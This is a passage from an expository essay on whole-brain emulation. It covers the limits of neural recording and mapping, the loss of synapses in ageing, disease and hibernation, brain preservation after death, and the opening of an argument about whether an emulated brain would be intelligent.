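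Voltage imaging uses a protein in the cell membrane whose brightness follows the membrane's voltage. It can show single spikes and the small voltage changes that fall short of a spike. But the signal is weak. A 100-millivolt change alters the brightness by 2 to 50%, whereas calcium indicators can brighten more than tenfold. The membrane also has much less room for the protein than the inside of the cell does. Collecting enough light within a few milliseconds takes strong illumination, which damages the cells, so sessions typically last minutes. The largest voltage recording that Zanichelli and colleagues describe sampled 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva more than 200 times a second, but the data came from a single fish.

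Electrodes are older and faster. A metal contact near a neuron picks up a small electrical pulse with each spike, and software groups the pulses by cell. Neuropixels, the most commonly used probe, is a silicon needle with 960 contacts and can read 384 of them at a time. Electrode arrays take 10,000 to 50,000 samples a second, and some implanted arrays last for years. With several probes in one mouse, researchers can record hundreds or perhaps a few thousand neurons at once, all close to a probe.

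These examples, all from Zanichelli and colleagues, show how the methods trade coverage against speed:

| Animal and method | Neurons | Samples per second | Length of recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm, calcium imaging | about 150 | 1.7 | 16 minutes per animal |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | over 70,000 | about 1 | about 2 hours |
| Mouse, calcium imaging (MICrONS) | about 75,000 | 6 to 10 | nearly 20 hours over 6 days |
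| Mouse, voltage imaging | over 300 | 400 | over 20 minutes |
| Human, Neuropixels during surgery | up to about 100 | tens of thousands | 10 to 20 minutes |

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even small brains are hard to record. As the worm crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The fly's brain contains air-filled breathing tubes that scatter light. One group surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but the images were too coarse in depth to separate cell bodies only 2 to 6 micrometres across. In a May 2026 overview, the Allen Institute still described the state of the art as recording tens of thousands to millions of neurons in small animals.

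All these methods measure electrical activity, either directly or through calcium. Researchers have tested fluorescent sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, which belong to the chemical part of the fast state. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. If an emulation has to track concentrations, as at level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, nearly all the recordings it would need are missing.

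### Physical limits in larger brains

Marblestone and colleagues (2013) asked in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* what it would take to record the activity of every neuron in a mouse brain at millisecond resolution. They concluded that all existing methods would have to improve by orders of magnitude. The obstacles are light scattering, heat, the space instruments take up, and the amount of data.

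Brain tissue scatters light, so an ordinary fluorescence microscope can image only about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into it. Two-photon microscopes reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres because they use infrared light, which scatters less, and make the protein glow only at the focus of the beam, where two photons arrive almost simultaneously. Three-photon microscopes are slower and heat the tissue more, but they reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. That depth covers much of a mouse's cortex, but not most of what lies below it. A human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom.

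Recording every neuron with a microscope would be hard even if the brain were perfectly transparent. Two-photon and three-photon microscopes usually scan a point of light across the tissue, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each and makes the signal noisier. A single beam measuring all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain 200 times a second would have 0.07 nanoseconds for each measurement, but a fluorescent molecule takes nanoseconds to emit light after it is excited. The microscope would therefore need a great many beams at once, and each beam would heat the brain, which works properly only within a narrow range of temperatures.

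Electrodes avoid the scattering problem but take up space. A Neuropixels needle is roughly 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick. If each one went 5 millimetres into a mouse's brain and picked up 500 neurons, which is generous, recording all 70 million neurons would take 140,000 needles. Their total volume would be about 1,000 cubic millimetres, more than twice the brain's own volume of about 440.

A more speculative idea is "neural dust", tiny implants powered and read by ultrasound. Researchers have made it work in the nerves and muscles of rodents, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that ultrasound methods could eventually record whole brains as large as a mouse's. But the proposed implants are 50 to 100 micrometres across. Even at the smaller size, one implant per neuron would take up twenty times the volume of a mouse's brain. If the implants were limited to 1% of the brain's volume, each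 would have to record about 2,000 neurons, whose spikes are very hard to tell apart from a single point.

The data rate is a smaller obstacle. At 200 measurements per neuron per second, a mouse brain would produce 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. The million-neuron recording produced about 2 million a second, or one seven-thousandth of what the mouse requires. (The Asimov Press essay gives the rate of such recordings as 20 images a second instead of two, which would make the fraction one seven-hundredth.) At one byte per measurement, the mouse's data would come to 14 gigabytes a second, which computers outside the skull could store. Getting the data out of the skull is harder, because implants that transmit more use more power and produce more heat.

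Recording every neuron in a human brain may eventually be possible, though Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain permanently out of reach. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and faster recently. Doubling every five years would take them from one million neurons to a whole mouse brain in about 30 years and to a human brain in about 80. But the recent records in mice come from neurons near the brain's surface, and better versions of the same microscopes will not reach the deep ones. Reaching those would require a new method, and nobody has demonstrated one that could record them all. The proteins used in imaging also require genetic engineering, so in humans only electrodes can currently record single neurons.

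### What can be mapped after death

A fixed brain doesn't move, and heat and blood supply no longer matter. Researchers can cut it into as many pieces as they like, share the pieces among hundreds of microscopes and take years to image them. Money and labour are therefore the main limits on mapping.

A mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses. The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. By January 2025 they had corrected just over 1,700 axons. A mapped human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, is about 0.00007% of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons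 would take about 150 million person-years.

So the cost of a complete map depends on how much of the checking can be done by software. The Asimov Press essay cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and correcting the result by hand would cost $7 to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program, PATHFINDER, that reduces the human work by a factor of about 80. If this held for a whole brain, correction would cost $90 to $260 million, and the total would be roughly $300 to $550 million. This is closer to the "low hundreds of millions" given late in the essay than to the $100 million given at its start. The essay multiplies by a thousand to estimate the cost of a first human map at about $100 billion. Finishing that map in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at their present speed.

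Expansion microscopy could supply the chemical information that most wiring maps lack. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. One recent method enlarges it sixteenfold. Dyes can then mark particular proteins. One group has imaged more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain, but nobody has done this for a whole brain.

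A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, possibly including some of its chemistry, is therefore plausible within a decade or two. By then, researchers may still be able to record the activity of only a few per cent of the mouse's neurons. The gap between mapping and recording would be far greater for humans. Anyone who wants to emulate a mammal's brain would need to know how much of the unrecorded activity could be inferred from the wiring.

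### Why wiring does not determine function

Wiring alone does not determine a circuit's activity. In lobsters and crabs, one circuit produces a steady rhythm that drives the stomach muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, built a three-cell computer model of it. They varied the ion channels in each cell and the strengths of the synapses between cells, and simulated more than 20 million combinations. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals.

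The 20 million versions shared one basic circuit layout, but 98% of them failed to produce the right rhythm, so the layout alone is not enough to predict what the circuit does. Even a perfect recording of the rhythm would not reveal the settings, because some of the 450,000 successful versions had almost indistinguishable activity despite wide differences in their channels and synapses. Neuroscientists call this *degeneracy*.

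Degeneracy may make emulation easier, because if many settings produce the same behaviour, a copy may not need exactly the right ones. But different settings are known to produce the same behaviour only under the conditions tested. Two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently to a drug, a fever or a week of learning. An emulation fitted to a few hours of recordings could match them all and still go wrong in new conditions.

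Researchers can narrow down the settings by interfering with the brain instead of just watching it. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by making A fire on its own and seeing whether B responds. Optogenetics allows this by giving neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that light can switch them on or off.

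Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. They activated neurons one after another with light and used calcium imaging to record how the others responded. The measurements often disagreed with predictions from the worm's wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells those neurons have no synapse with. Some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The measured atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

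The worm may be an extreme case, because it relies unusually heavily on signals that bypass synapses and many of its neurons don't spike. A mammal's wiring could be a better guide, but nobody has made a comparable atlas of a mammal's brain.

Some evidence also suggests that wiring can reveal a lot. Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from the brainstem of one larval zebrafish, in a region that holds the eyes steady. They built a very simple model in which a connection's strength depended on the number of synapses, and added what was already known about which cells excite and which inhibit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed across each population of neurons, measured in 20 other fish. This is impressive for such a simple model, but the result concerns populations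 in a circuit with one well-understood job and reveals little about what any particular neuron does.

### Inferring function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, to learn how to fill gaps in the data from large ones. A team would record as many neurons as possible in a worm, fish or fly, and activate or silence some of them to see what changes. It would then map the wiring and key molecules of the same animal. Using paired recordings and maps from many animals, it would train a model to estimate how a neuron responds to its inputs from the neuron's shape, connections and proteins. Researchers could then apply this model to a mouse, and eventually to a human brain that they had scanned but never recorded in full.

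The method is plausible because a neuron's electrical behaviour depends on physical features, such as its shape and ion channels, and many of these survive in fixed tissue. It should also need far fewer recordings if a brain scan can rule out most of the possible settings in advance. One project trained neural networks on activity from 284 worms, without any wiring data, and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

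It is much less certain that the lessons will carry over from one animal to another. In mice, a network trained on visual cortex recordings from eight animals predicted activity better than networks trained on each mouse separately. In zebrafish, training a model first on two other fish did not help it predict a third. The zebrafish result comes from a single early attempt, and neither model used wiring. Each model also covered only one species, whereas the proposal requires lessons to carry over from fish to mice and from mice to people. The Asimov Press essay calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

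Several results would count strongly against it. Even with the wiring, proteins and recordings of a hundred zebrafish, the model's predictions for the next fish might stop improving while they were still much worse than the fish's own variability would explain. More data of the same kind would then not help, because the scans would be missing something important. A worse result would be if pairs of neurons that looked the same in every measured respect kept responding differently to the same input, since whatever made the difference might not survive in dead tissue. The model might also work in fish but fail in mice. The MICrONS data allow an early test of this because they include both the wiring and the activity of the same piece of mouse cortex. For regions too deep to image, researchers could use electrodes to check the predictions for a few hundred neurons.

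An upload would also have to reproduce what distinguishes one individual from another. According to the Asimov Press essay, the first emulations will probably be generic because their data will come from many animals. A model could pass every test above by predicting what a typical neuron of each type does in a typical mouse, yet miss the differences that make one mouse bold and its litter-mate timid. To check for those differences, researchers would have to scan both mice and test whether the model's predictions, based on the scans alone, could match each recording to the right mouse.

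## Neural decay in life, at death and in the copy

Even a scan detailed enough to distinguish a bold mouse from its timid litter-mate would record each brain only as it was on the day of the scan. Brains lose neurons and synapses in old age, lose them much faster in some diseases, and start to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. An emulation would start from whatever structure remained when the brain was scanned, and it may decay in different ways once it is running.

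### Ageing and dementia

Healthy ageing kills relatively few neurons. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) estimated neuron numbers in the cerebral cortex of 94 people who had died aged 20 to 90, and found a difference of about 10% over that span. Synapse loss seems to be greater, though some of the best measurements come from animals. Dumitriu and colleagues (2010) found that old monkeys had about a third fewer dendritic spines in part of the prefrontal cortex than young ones. Most of the missing spines were thin, and thin spines come and go more readily than large ones. A copy of a healthy 80-year-old would therefore probably keep most of what she knew but, like her, be slower to learn than a young person.

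Alzheimer's disease does far more damage and concentrates it in areas that matter for memory. Gómez-Isla and colleagues (1996) counted neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which relays most information from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus, a structure needed to form new memories of events. In one layer, people with very mild dementia had about 60% fewer neurons than healthy people, and people with severe dementia had about 90% fewer. The healthy brains showed no measurable loss between the ages of about 60 and 90. Scheff and colleagues (2007) found 55% fewer synapses in part of the hippocampus in people with mild Alzheimer's than in people with no impairment. Both studies were small, with at most a few dozen brains each, and because they compared different people after death, they cannot show how fast any one person declined.

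A copy made late in life would inherit this decay. If researchers scan a man of 82 with moderate Alzheimer's, an accurate emulation will have moderate Alzheimer's too, including his disorientation in familiar places. Engineers could try to repair the model before starting it, since adding a synapse in software is easier than adding one in a living brain. New, generic neurons in the entorhinal cortex might allow the copy to form memories again, but they could not restore his memory of his wedding day if the only trace of it was in synapses that had disappeared before the scan.

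Some of those memories may be out of reach rather than destroyed, at least early in the disease. In *Hibernating hints at dementia therapy*, BBC News asked the neuroscientist Giovanna Mallucci whether restoring people's synapses could restore their memories. She replied "Absolutely", because much of the decline in memory goes along with synapse loss. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* offers some support, reporting that mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition regained a fear memory after a single bout of torpor, a brief natural state similar to hibernation. But torpor cannot replace dead neurons, and a mouse's fear of a box is very different from a person's knowledge of her own life.

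### Mice that lost half their synapses

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that mice had kept their memories despite losing more than half the synapses in the hippocampus. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* attributes the finding to *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

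The team first trained the mice on memory tasks. In one task, mice learned to expect a mild shock to the paws in a particular box, and the team later measured how much they froze there and in a neutral box. In another, they learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze. The team then switched on a group of neurons that puts mice into a state resembling hibernation, and kept the animals in it for two days. Other mice had the same training but were not put into this state.

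University of Tsukuba's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) reports that the brains of hibernating mice began to remove synapses within 30 minutes. More than half of the synapses in the hippocampus were gone within 24 hours, and neurons there fired about 70% less. After waking, the mice still froze in the right box and found the pellets as easily as before. Their place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, kept their maps of the surroundings.

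In these mice, large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones, although neuroscientists have usually assumed that large spines, which belong to strong synapses, preserve memories. To find out which synapses lasted, Lin and colleagues attached fluorescent labels to synapses between neurons involved in a memory, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. The surviving synapses tended to be in tight clusters or to share an axon ending that contacted several spines. Another group of mice spent a long time under anaesthesia and received a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. These mice lost many synapses too, but they also lost the clusters and the memories.

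The experiment shows that enough structure survived to rebuild the memory. Many of the lost spines regrew at the same places on the same dendrites, as GEN's *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* notes. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad, relaying a *New Scientist* article, reports that the lost connections returned within a day of waking and that the memory test came five days after waking. If that second-hand account is right, the mice were not tested while half their synapses were missing, so the result does not show that they could have remembered anything in that state.

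If someone had preserved one of these mice in the middle of hibernation and mapped its synapses, an emulation built from that map would have half the usual number. It could not regrow the rest unless it also included whatever guides spines back to their old positions. That guidance might come from the surviving clusters, or from molecules that a wiring map leaves out.

It is also unclear how much the clusters explain. Yu-Ju Lin, the first author, told GEN that the team has found a correlation but has not yet proven a causal link. The comparison with anaesthetised mice doesn't prove one either, because those mice differed in several ways, including the drug. The pruning may also depend on how the state comes about or how long it lasts, since the torpor study found no synapse loss after a single natural bout.

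An older experiment suggests something similar. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. They gave some of the mice a drug that stopped those neurons from building stronger synapses and extra spines. These mice seemed to have forgotten the place, but they froze when the researchers activated the labelled neurons with light. The cells had kept their pattern of connections to one another without the usual strengthening.

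Both experiments suggest that long-term memory depends more on which neurons connect than on how large each synapse is. This would help anyone working from dead tissue, because electron microscopes show connections more reliably than their strengths. But the strengths still affect how the network behaves, so a copy that got them wrong might hold a memory it could not retrieve, as the mice in Ryan and colleagues' study did.

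### Graceful degradation in a Hopfield network

Engineers say that a system degrades gracefully if it gets gradually worse as its parts fail, instead of stopping when the first one breaks. A Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory, shows how a network of neurons can do this.

Take *N* = 1,000 units, each of which is either +1 or −1, and store 50 random patterns in the connections between them. The strength of the connection between units *i* and *j* is

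*wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ ξⱼᵏ*,

where *ξᵢᵏ* is the value of unit *i* in pattern *k*. The connection is positive if the two units agree in most patterns and negative if they mostly disagree. To recall a pattern, each unit adds up its inputs, *hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ*, where *sⱼ* is the present value of unit *j*. It then becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

When the network starts in one of its stored patterns, the part of the connections that stores this pattern pushes every unit towards its correct value, through about 1,000 contributions of 1/1,000 each, which add up to a signal of 1. The other 49 patterns add about 49,000 contributions of the same size but with random signs. These mostly cancel and leave noise with a standard deviation of √49,000/1,000, or about 0.22. The signal is about 4.5 times that standard deviation, and a unit takes the wrong value only when the noise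 exceeds the signal in the wrong direction.

If damage removes connections at random and leaves a fraction *c*, the signal falls to *c*. The noise falls only to √*c* times its old value, because removing random terms also removes some of the cancelling. Rounding 49 patterns to 50, the ratio of signal to noise is

*c / √(0.05c) = √(c/0.05)*.

The normal distribution then gives the chance that a unit goes wrong on the first step, and multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number of errors.

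| Fraction of connections kept | Signal-to-noise ratio | Expected wrong units out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | about 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 159 |

Each memory is a pattern spread over all the connections, so losing half of them makes about one unit in a thousand wrong when the pattern is recalled.

The first step understates the damage when few connections are left, because the wrong units send wrong signals in the next step. With a tenth of the connections, a rough calculation that treats the noise as independent at each step gives 79 errors, then 117, then 139, and eventually about 190. On the same assumption, recall disappears once *c* falls below about 0.08. Real networks of this kind fail with somewhat more connections left, because the noise is not independent. Recall therefore declines slowly at first and then sharply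 as connections are lost, and it is hard to tell from a mildly damaged network's recall how close the sharp decline is.

The brain has some redundancy of this sort. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, mention an experiment on neurons in the visual cortex that respond best to lines at a particular angle. Researchers cut whole branches off the neurons' dendrites, destroying thousands of synapses, but the preferred angles hardly changed.

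But the toy network differs from a brain in several ways that make losing connections less harmful. It loses connections at random, whereas Alzheimer's destroys most of the neurons in one layer of the entorhinal cortex and cuts off a main route to the hippocampus. Its patterns are unrelated, so they interfere with one another less than a person's memories of twenty similar Christmases would. Its threshold is zero, so halving every input changes nothing, whereas a real neuron that loses half its excitatory input may stop firing unless its remaining synapses strengthen to compensate. The network also does nothing except recall. The example shows that losing half the connections need not destroy a memory, but not how much loss a human brain can take.

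### After the heart stops

A person loses consciousness roughly ten seconds after the heart stops, and the EEG usually goes flat within about half a minute. The neurons still have some ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps in their membranes, but they use it up over the next few minutes. Charged atoms then leak across the membranes, the voltages collapse, and the neurons release large amounts of the neurotransmitter glutamate. Calcium floods into the cells and activates enzymes that digest proteins and membranes. Water follows the charged atoms in and makes the cells swell.

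The fast state has gone by this stage. Patients who recover from cold circulatory arrest show that losing much of it need not matter. The slow state breaks down more gradually, as enzymes dissolve the synapses and membranes that a scanner would have to trace.

McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, how long the brain's wiring stays readable after cardiac arrest. They assumed that cooling of the head begins within minutes and that future imaging is as good as it can be. For the time by which there was an even chance that the synapses had become untraceable, most answers ranged from 3–6 hours to 2–5 days. For near certainty, most ranged from 1–2 days to 5–10 days.

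These numbers are less certain than they look. Respondents estimated when it would become "impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses", which could mean that just over 5% are lost or that 95% are, and they may not all have read it the same way. Nobody knows how many lost synapses would be too many. Several respondents also relied on the same 2020 electron-microscope study of rat brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

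### Fixing a brain before it breaks down

The usual way to stop decay is to fix the tissue with aldehydes, chemicals that tie proteins to their neighbours so that they can no longer move or break apart. Fixation kills any cell that is still alive. Fixed tissue still deteriorates very slowly, so the next step is to cool it. Ordinary freezing would form ice crystals that tear the tissue apart, but aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation prevents this by pumping in a concentrated cryoprotectant after fixation, so that the water sets like glass when it cools.

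Both solutions have to travel through the brain's blood vessels. After the heart stops, clots form, and swelling cells squeeze the smallest vessels shut. A brain can therefore become impossible to preserve properly long before its wiring is unreadable. Brain banks often immerse the whole brain in fixative instead, but the fixative takes days or weeks to reach the middle of a human brain, and the deep tissue decays in the meantime.

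Nectome, an American company that wants to preserve people for possible emulation, tested how long blood vessels stay usable after the heart stops. A March 2026 preprint, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, describes its work on pigs, whose brains and blood vessels resemble ours. *Huge leap for brain preservation* reports that the team inserted a tube into the heart about 10 minutes after cardiac arrest, flushed out the blood and pumped in preserving solutions. If the washout began within about 14 minutes of the arrest, electron microscopy showed clean tissue. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that when it began closer to 18 minutes, the cells had clearly started to break down. In the good samples, the team could see intact membranes and synapses, and could trace fibres in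 three dimensions. Future Timeline (2026) adds that such brains might keep at about −35 °C, far more cheaply than in liquid nitrogen.

The preprint had not yet been peer reviewed, and the people who ran the study have a service to sell. Tracing fibres in samples is also a weaker test than mapping a whole brain, since a blocked vessel could spoil a region that nobody sampled. Critics quoted by Infobae object that well-preserved structure doesn't guarantee that memories could be recovered from it. That objection is strongest for the brain's chemistry, because fixation holds most proteins in place but lets many small molecules wash out, and the main test of success so far has been whether the wiring looks traceable.

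With a limit of 14 minutes, preservation after an ordinary death would rarely be practical, because the team would have to be at the bedside with its equipment ready. Nectome therefore planned to work in Oregon, where doctors may help terminally ill people to die at a chosen time. Oregon's law requires patients to be capable of making the decision and to have no more than about six months to live. People with Alzheimer's can rarely still make that decision when they are so close to death, so the people whose brains deteriorate most while they wait could seldom use this route.

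Some researchers are trying to preserve brains without aldehydes. Gregory Fahy, who helped to develop the combined method, and his colleagues reported in another 2026 preprint that they had turned whole rabbit brains to glass using only a cryoprotectant, according to an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. They also examined small samples from the brain of L. Stephen Cole, a researcher on ageing who had asked Fahy to preserve him before he died in 2014. The samples had no ice damage, but they had shrunk enough to obscure the anatomy until the team rehydrated them.

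Tissue preserved without aldehydes might still work after warming. ECOticias' *Scientists have succeeded in reactivating a mouse's hippocampus* describes slices of mouse hippocampus that kept their structure, metabolism and electrical signalling after being stored as glass (vitrified). When the researchers vitrified whole brains at about −140 °C and cut slices from them afterwards, few attempts succeeded. If the success rate improves, researchers could test whether a preserved brain's circuits still respond properly, instead of judging the brain only by how it looks.

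### BrainEx and Bexorg

Experiments on dead brains show that cells last longer than the timeline above might suggest. Vrselja and colleagues at Yale (2019) took pig brains from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, connected them to BrainEx, a system that pumped a blood substitute through the vessels at body temperature for six hours. Small vessels carried fluid again and responded to drugs, cells used oxygen and sugar, and some synapses became spontaneously active. Untreated brains kept decaying. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that the results contradicted the long-held belief that such activity stops for good within seconds or minutes of losing oxygen.

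The brains never showed the coordinated electrical activity associated with consciousness. However, the solution contained a drug that suppresses neuronal firing, which the team included partly to prevent any chance of awareness. So we can't know from the experiment whether organised activity could have returned. The experiment restored some cell functions in tissue that, as far as anyone could tell, had no thoughts or sensations.

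The result doesn't contradict Nectome's 14 minutes either, because Vrselja's team tested whether cells could resume some of their functions, while Nectome tested whether every fibre would remain traceable. Animals in a slaughterhouse also lose most of their blood, which probably leaves less to clot in the brain.

Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale research, uses the same approach to test drugs on donated human brains. The process restores metabolism and molecular activity but not the electrical activity of a working brain, and it does not show that a donor's memories are still there. For emulation, such brains may be most useful for studying human receptors and drug responses in an intact organ, which would help fill in the chemistry missing from wiring maps.

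### What neuroscientists and doctors believe

No experiment has yet read a memory out of a preserved brain, so the best evidence on whether this is possible is expert opinion. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists in 2025. About 70% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on patterns of connections and synaptic strengths rather than finer molecular details. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved with aldehydes and cryoprotectants would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was about 40%, and estimates varied widely.

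Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have since surveyed more than 300 physicians in the United States on a related question. The physicians' median estimate of the probability that preservation under the right conditions "could retain sufficient neural information for future revival" was 25.5%, according to Formosa Deportiva. Just over a quarter found it "somewhat or very plausible" that preservation could make revival possible. Epocrates reports that neurosurgeons gave revival the highest ratings and doctors in palliative care and radiology the lowest.

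People who work in biostasis are more confident about structure. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to take a survey, and 22 replied. Seventeen of 21 agreed or strongly agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and in "ensembles of synaptic strengths". The same number said that traceable wiring in enough samples could make them more than 95% confident that a brain had kept the information behind identity and most long-term memories. Four said that no indirect measure could convince them, and one wanted experiments showing that preserved wiring goes along with preserved memories.

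The neuroscientists' 40% and the doctors' 25% are estimates of different things. Decoding one memory is much easier than reviving a person, so someone who doubts revival might still expect the memories to be readable. Doctors also have no special training in how memory works. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues publicly for brain preservation, and many of the biostasis respondents work in the field professionally, so there may be some bias in who agreed to answer. Still, the surveys give little evidence that experts dismiss the idea, or that they think it will probably work.

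A better test would be to train mice on one of two tasks, preserve their brains, and ask researchers to identify from the scans alone which task each mouse had learned. Success would show that at least one kind of memory survives preservation in a readable form. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the information might still be there in a form nobody can yet read.

Despite doctors' doubts about revival, about 71% supported giving patients anti-clotting drugs before death, which would keep blood vessels open for longer. For patients who had chosen an assisted death, 44% supported starting preservation once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% opposed it. Starting then would avoid nearly all the decay described above, but no country currently allows it.

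### Decay in a running emulation

A stored file does not decay as tissue does, because computers can detect and correct errors in it and anyone can keep spare copies. Once the emulation runs, though, its slow state changes according to whatever plasticity rule its makers gave it.

An emulation might continue to age. A model at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale contains only spiking neurons and synapses, so it has no arteries that could harden or proteins that could clump together. A level 7 model also follows protein concentrations and gene activity, so a faithful copy would include many of the processes that wear out a brain. The more detail the makers need, the more of the body's decay they are likely to copy. They could try to switch off the harmful processes, but some of them are also useful. For example, certain immune proteins that mark synapses for removal in mouse models of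 Alzheimer's also help a young brain prune connections it doesn't need.

The simplest way to prevent ageing is to hold the slow state constant, which also prevents learning. The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, gives some idea of what this would be like. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still talk and reason, and he scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. He got better with practice at tracing a star in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. A frozen emulation could not learn even a skill like this. It could follow a conversation for as long as its fast state retained what had been said, but by the next morning it would not remember the visitor it had talked to.

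If the makers let the slow state change but leave out the processes that keep it stable, the copy will drift. In the two-neuron example, the plasticity rule strengthens the synapse from A to B whenever A spikes shortly before B. The stronger synapse makes A's spikes more likely to set off B, which strengthens the synapse again. Real neurons limit this partly by weakening all their incoming synapses when they have been firing too much. Without a process like this, activity could grow until the model had something like an epileptic seizure.

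A much smaller fault could do the same damage slowly. Suppose that an error in the rule strengthens excitatory synapses by an extra 0.1% each day. Nobody would notice this in a week of testing, but the synapses would be 44% too strong after a year and three times their correct strength after three years. An emulation running at ten times normal speed would reach that point in less than four months. Tests of an emulation must therefore cover long stretches of simulated time, and the roughly 30-second predictions used to judge today's zebrafish models provide almost no evidence about drift.

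Living brains also change over time, so not every change in an emulation is a fault. When a mouse runs through the same maze day after day, the set of neurons that respond to the maze slowly changes. Touchstone (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck describing memories as "passed among neurons". A Heidelberg University press release about research on synapses in the hippocampus compares them to an ant trail, which stays in place although individual ants wander. An emulation whose neurons kept exactly the same roles for years would be less like a brain than one whose neurons changed roles while its memories lasted. Tests should check whether the copy forgets, and changes its habits and temperament, at about the same rate as an ordinary person.

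If an emulation begins to fail, its operators can restore a copy saved a month earlier, a remedy no living patient has. The emulation then loses a month of memories. If the law of plasticity is wrong, restoring the copy only delays the failure, because the copy will drift in the same way until someone corrects the law.

### How much decay would leave no mind

Most decay affects which mind the copy has and how able that mind is. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may not recognise her daughter, but she can feel pain and enjoy music, and hardly anyone doubts that she is conscious. If emulations can be conscious at all, an accurate copy of her brain should be conscious too, with the same impairments. A badly preserved brain might likewise produce someone who could think and feel but lacked most of the original person's memories. Whether the original person would have survived is a question about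 identity.

The damage would have to go much further before there was no mind to copy. A brain left warm for several days would probably reach that point, and so would a model whose errors kept it silent or stuck in a seizure. Intense firing isn't enough, since neurons fire intensely in a generalised seizure and people still lose consciousness. Nobody knows how much damage it would take, and the amount probably differs for memory and for experience. The toy network lost all recall when it had less than about 8% of its connections left, but a person who could recall nothing about her life might still be awake and in pain.

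## Whether an emulated brain would be intelligent

A copy as badly damaged as that could not do much, whatever it felt. For an accurate copy of a healthy brain, the argument that it would be intelligent is short:

1. Intelligence is a capacity to solve problems and to learn across many kinds of situation.
2. A sufficiently detailed emulation has the capacities of the brain it copies.
3. So the emulation is as intelligent as the original.

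The conclusion is only that an accurate emulation would be as intelligent as its original. An emulated fruit fly would be as intelligent as a fruit fly, and an emulated engineer could do engineering. Formal measures of intelligence exist, but the ordinary meaning of the word is enough to see where the argument might fail.

### Block's lookup table

The first premise judges intelligence by what a system can do. The philosopher Ned Block argued against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that behaves as an intelligent system would but has no intelligence.

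Suppose a judge chats with a machine by keyboard for an hour. Its programmers have already written down every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks make sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next remark. It will reply sensibly to anything. If the judge teaches it a new word, it will even seem to learn the word, because the programmers wrote down that conversation too. But the machine only searches a list, and Block concluded that any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.

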